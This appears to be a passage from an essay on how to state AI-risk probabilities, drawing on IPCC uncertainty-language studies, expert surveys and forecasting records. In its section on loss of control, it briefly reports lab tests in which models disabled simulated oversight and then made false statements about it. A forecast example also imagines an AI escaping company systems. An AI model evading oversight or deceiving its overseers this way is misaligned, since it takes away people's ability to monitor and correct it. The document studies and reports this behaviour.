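### How readers understand the IPCC's words

Budescu and colleagues tested the likelihood scale on 223 volunteers, mostly students. Each read 13 sentences and estimated the probability the authors intended. Some had no guidance, some could open the IPCC's table by clicking a button, and others saw the numbers beside the words in every sentence. The next table compares the median estimates.

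| Term | IPCC meaning | Words alone or with a separate table | Numbers beside the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Without numbers in the sentence, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Printing the numbers beside the words reduced the share of estimates outside the IPCC's definitions from 53% to 41%.

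The separate table helped much less. Budescu and colleagues also asked people for the lowest and highest probabilities each sentence could mean. Only 6% of these ranges fell entirely within the official definition when people had no guidance, compared with 13.5% when they could consult the table. An AI developer that defines its terms in an appendix should therefore expect few readers to use the definitions.

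The results for low probabilities may exaggerate the problem. Half of the "unlikely" and "very unlikely" sentences contained a double negative, such as a claim that heat waves are very unlikely not to become more frequent. Some readers may have been confused by the double negative rather than by the probability term.

A later study, described in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), found the same pattern in many countries. Nearly 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages read eight IPCC sentences, and in every sample their estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Budescu's university, Fordham, reported that most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, and that adding numbers doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net that even with the numbers,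 only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions. Budescu told them that people may have mixed in their own opinions about the climate.

This bias makes climate findings seem weaker, because the IPCC rates most of its prominent findings "likely" or "very likely". But it would make a low estimate of AI extinction risk seem higher. If a government called the risk "very unlikely" and meant 2%, many readers would take it to mean 20% or 30%. The obvious remedy is to give the number alongside the phrase.

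Budescu also wants the IPCC to redefine its probability terms to match ordinary usage. Definitions that his team derived from American readers matched about 40% of British and Australian readers' estimates, while the IPCC's matched 26%. Part of the gain probably comes from widening the extreme categories, since more estimates fall within a wider range.

The confidence scale also causes problems, even for the people who write IPCC reports. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked report authors what probabilities they associated with phrases such as "likely, with medium confidence". The official range for "likely" is the same at every level of confidence, but the IPCC authors gave wider ranges when confidence was medium than when it was high. That is a sensible way to treat weak evidence, but it means they don't fully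 separate the two scales. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of three IPCC special reports, notes that the IPCC hadn't updated the system since 2010 despite complaints that authors applied it inconsistently. People who read about the reports in the news probably understand the scale less well. In Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, James Painter, who studies how the media report climate risk, says that probabilities are easier to understand than levels of confidence.

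### Estimates that name their conditions

Stating the condition behind an estimate stops people from mistaking a scenario for a forecast. This works best when the forecaster gives estimates under at least two conditions, so readers can see how much the conditions matter. Bengio and colleagues report a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts said 20% and superforecasters said 8%. The superforecasters said 18% if AI were to outperform human researchers on month-long research projects. If AI reaches that milestone, readers will know roughly how far to revise the estimate.

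The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 that applied the same method to harm. Forecasters answered many of its questions, such as how much money people will lose to cybercrime, under specific scenarios for AI progress. By comparing the answers, the institute estimates part of the additional risk from rapid progress.

Conditions that name a policy are more useful to governments, but they can mislead. Suppose AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or fairly safe, and that strict rules would halve the risk either way.

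| | Risk without rules | Risk with rules | Chance that governments adopt rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous | 20% | 10% | 80% |
| AI is fairly safe | 2% | 1% | 20% |

Governments in this example mostly adopt rules when they see signs of danger. Someone who learns only that a government has adopted rules can infer that AI is probably dangerous, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 8.2%. If they learned instead that it hadn't, they would put the chance at 5.6%. A forecaster who correctly reported both figures would seem to show that rules increase the risk, although they always halve it. The question should therefore be what would happen if a government imposed the rules tomorrow, whatever it had seen.

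Conditional estimates are also harder to test, because nobody can score a forecast whose condition never comes true. And people often drop the condition when they repeat the number.

### The full spread of expert views

A median can make a divided field look united. Suppose all ten experts on one panel put the risk at 5%, while on a second panel four say 0.1%, two say 5% and four say 50%. The median is 5% for both panels, but only the first panel agrees. Publishing every answer shows the disagreement and reminds readers that the estimates are opinions. A single median for everyone in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for example, would have hidden the gap between superforecasters and AI experts.

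The spread is more useful when reported with the share of experts whose estimates exceed a threshold that matters for a decision. In the example, the stronger precaution is justified if the risk exceeds 1%, and everyone on the united panel and six of the ten experts on the divided panel think it does. The weaker precaution needs a risk above 10%, and no one on the united panel and four experts on the divided panel think the risk is that high.

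The organiser has to collect the experts' answers before they talk to each other. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down an assessment before the discussion starts.

The main danger is that readers will treat the spread of expert estimates as a prediction interval. The spread shows where experts' best guesses lie, and those guesses may all be wrong in the same direction, as most forecasters' were about AI's progress in mathematics. It also depends on whom the organiser invites, and it lets headline writers pick the most extreme estimate.

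Bengio and colleagues describe the spread of expert opinion in words, reporting that some experts consider a loss of control implausible while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given its severity. Readers learn that experts disagree, but not how many hold each view or how far apart the views are.

### Near-term forecasts with a published record

Among these practices, only publishing forecasts that resolve soon can expose overprecision by comparing estimates with outcomes. Suppose a forecaster publishes 20 forecasts of separate AI incidents and gives each a 10% chance of happening within two years. If she is calibrated and the incidents are independent, the chance that five or more happen is only about 4%. If five do happen, readers have good reason to think her estimates are too low. Experiments on advice support publishing such a record, since confident advisers lost most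 of their advantage when people could see whether they had been right.

The Safety Report includes forecasts that could be checked within months. Bengio and colleagues quote experts who gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% on FrontierMath's undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. AI had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. They also wrote that if the existing trend continued, AI could complete software tasks of several hours, with 80% reliability, by 2027. It managed three-hour tasks in April 2026, two months after publication. One surprise doesn't prove that a forecaster is miscalibrated, and these two are related, but both forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Readers can't tell whether any of the report's statements on losing control overstate or understate the risk.

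A record takes years to build, and forecasters can improve theirs by choosing easy questions. A bigger problem is that the questions that resolve are rarely the ones people most want answered. The tournament's results suggest that a good record on test scores is little evidence that someone's p(doom) is accurate. Questions about actual harm are closer to what people want to know. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey included some, such as the chance of a relatively small harmful event caused by AI and the chance that a major government restricts the release of a model.

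### Mechanisms and evidence without a probability

Bengio and colleagues mostly chose this practice for loss of control. They explain that a loss of control would require AI capable of undermining human control, a tendency to use those abilities harmfully, and people who deploy it where it can do damage, and they review the evidence on each. In laboratory tests, for example, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. But models could not yet reliably complete some steps needed to copy themselves to new computers, such as passing cloud companies' identity checks. They concluded in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control.

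Readers can dispute each part of this account, and they have no number to mistake for a measurement. This probably also made it easier for so many experts and national representatives to work on one text. Gowers wrote about extinction risk in a similar way. He set out arguments, replies and replies to those replies, and said he was far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position.

However, readers who get no number will supply their own. The report's summary said that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* restated this as AI having improved at working autonomously and the risk of losing control still existing. A reader could take that to mean a probability of one in a million or one in two. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,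 Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary for lawyers, did better by keeping the point that experts' views vary widely.

The OECD's four scenarios for 2030 have a related weakness, which is that they come without probabilities. They range from a halt in progress to AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work, and the report calls all four plausible. A halt now looks less likely because AI has kept improving since February, but readers can't tell whether the experts had given it a 5% or a 40% chance. People can also treat whichever scenario they prefer as the expected one, as many did with RCP8.5.

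A government can't avoid estimating the risk by declining to state a number. If it accepts the costs and benefits in the example but rejects the stronger precaution, it is acting as though the risk were below 1%. Policies that help at any level of risk don't require such an estimate, but only for as long as those policies are sufficient.

### One statement in four versions

Evan Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10% within a decade" is short, and journalists mostly repeated it correctly. The table shows how an imaginary researcher with a similar view could have expressed that view. The figures are invented, and the headlines are ones a hurried editor might write from them.

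| Practice | Full statement about human extinction from AI | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Range with a reason | "About 15% by late 2036. I could defend anything from 5% to 40%, mainly because nobody knows whether today's safety methods will work on far more capable AI." | AI has up to a 40% chance of killing everyone |
| Separate confidence | "More than 10% by late 2036. I have low confidence in that figure, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree." | Expert has low confidence that AI will kill us |
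| Named policies | "About 20% by late 2036 if governments add no new rules, and 5% if they make companies prove a model is safe before building a stronger one." | New rules could cut extinction risk from 20% to 5% |
| Forecast with a record | "I give a 30% chance that by the end of 2028, an AI will copy itself out of a company's systems and run for a week. Of my last 40 forecasts at about 30%, 13 came true." | AI could escape within two years |

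Unlike the original statement, the range shows that the researcher could defend a figure below 10%. "More than 10%" would justify the weaker precaution, but "5% to 40%" doesn't settle whether it is justified. An editor can keep only the top of the range, or shorten the statement to "around 15%", and the shortened version loses nearly all of the uncertainty. When van der Bles and colleagues put "around" before a migration figure, readers considered it no more uncertain than the number alone.

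Separating confidence from likelihood makes clear that the figure is a judgement. If an editor cuts the second sentence, the original claim is unchanged. But the headline in the table reverses the meaning, because "low confidence" sounds like a low probability. The researcher could avoid this by replacing the technical term with "this is my judgement, and the evidence behind it is thin."

The version with two policies keeps its meaning best when shortened, because the contrast between them is the newsworthy part. It also gives readers something to do about the risk. But it leaves out the researcher's overall estimate, which is 15% if she thinks there is a two in three chance of no new rules. The headline also makes a guess about a policy's effect sound like a trial result. If an editor keeps only the 20%, the statement becomes more alarming than the one it replaced.

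The forecast with a record doesn't mention extinction, and nobody could infer a 10% chance that everyone dies from a 30% chance of an escape. The headline also leaves out the probability and the record, but it keeps the date, so readers can at least check in January 2029 whether the escape happened. The researcher would do best to publish the forecast with a record alongside one of the other versions.

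### Whether careful statements can compete

The evidence suggests that careful speakers lose influence to careless ones only when they express uncertainty in certain ways. Verbal hedges reduce trust, and people share heavily hedged claims less, but giving a best guess with a numerical range has little or no such effect. So a careful researcher can say "15%, and I could defend 5% to 40%" and remain competitive, while "it is possible that the risk might be significant" would be trusted less and shared less. She can also write the one-sentence version of her estimate herself before an editor does.

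Institutions can remove some of the competition for attention by setting common rules for their own authors and witnesses, though these rules don't bind people who post on social media. IPCC authors must all use the same table of terms, so none of them can gain attention by choosing more dramatic ones. A parliamentary committee could similarly ask every witness on AI for the chance of the same event by the same date, with and without a particular law. Budescu and colleagues point out that people disagree about a probability partly because they imagine different events, so a shared definition would help even if the witnesses' numbers remained far apart.

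The opposite worry is that wide ranges encourage governments to do nothing. Budescu and colleagues observe that some critics of the IPCC use uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss its findings. This is a mistake, because a wide range can still settle a decision. In the decision example, a range of 2% to 20% is enough to justify the stronger precaution. A forecaster who expects this reaction can state which decisions her range settles, so that opponents have to dispute its low end instead of just pointing to its width.

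A range can also protect its author from criticism. Someone who says "0.1% to 50%" has told readers almost nothing, and nothing short of extinction will make her look wrong. Giving her best guess would open her to a little more criticism, as would listing the evidence that would change it. Critics can also ask which precautions she would pay for. If she decides by expected cost and supports the precaution that removes only a hundredth of the risk, she must believe the risk is above 10%.
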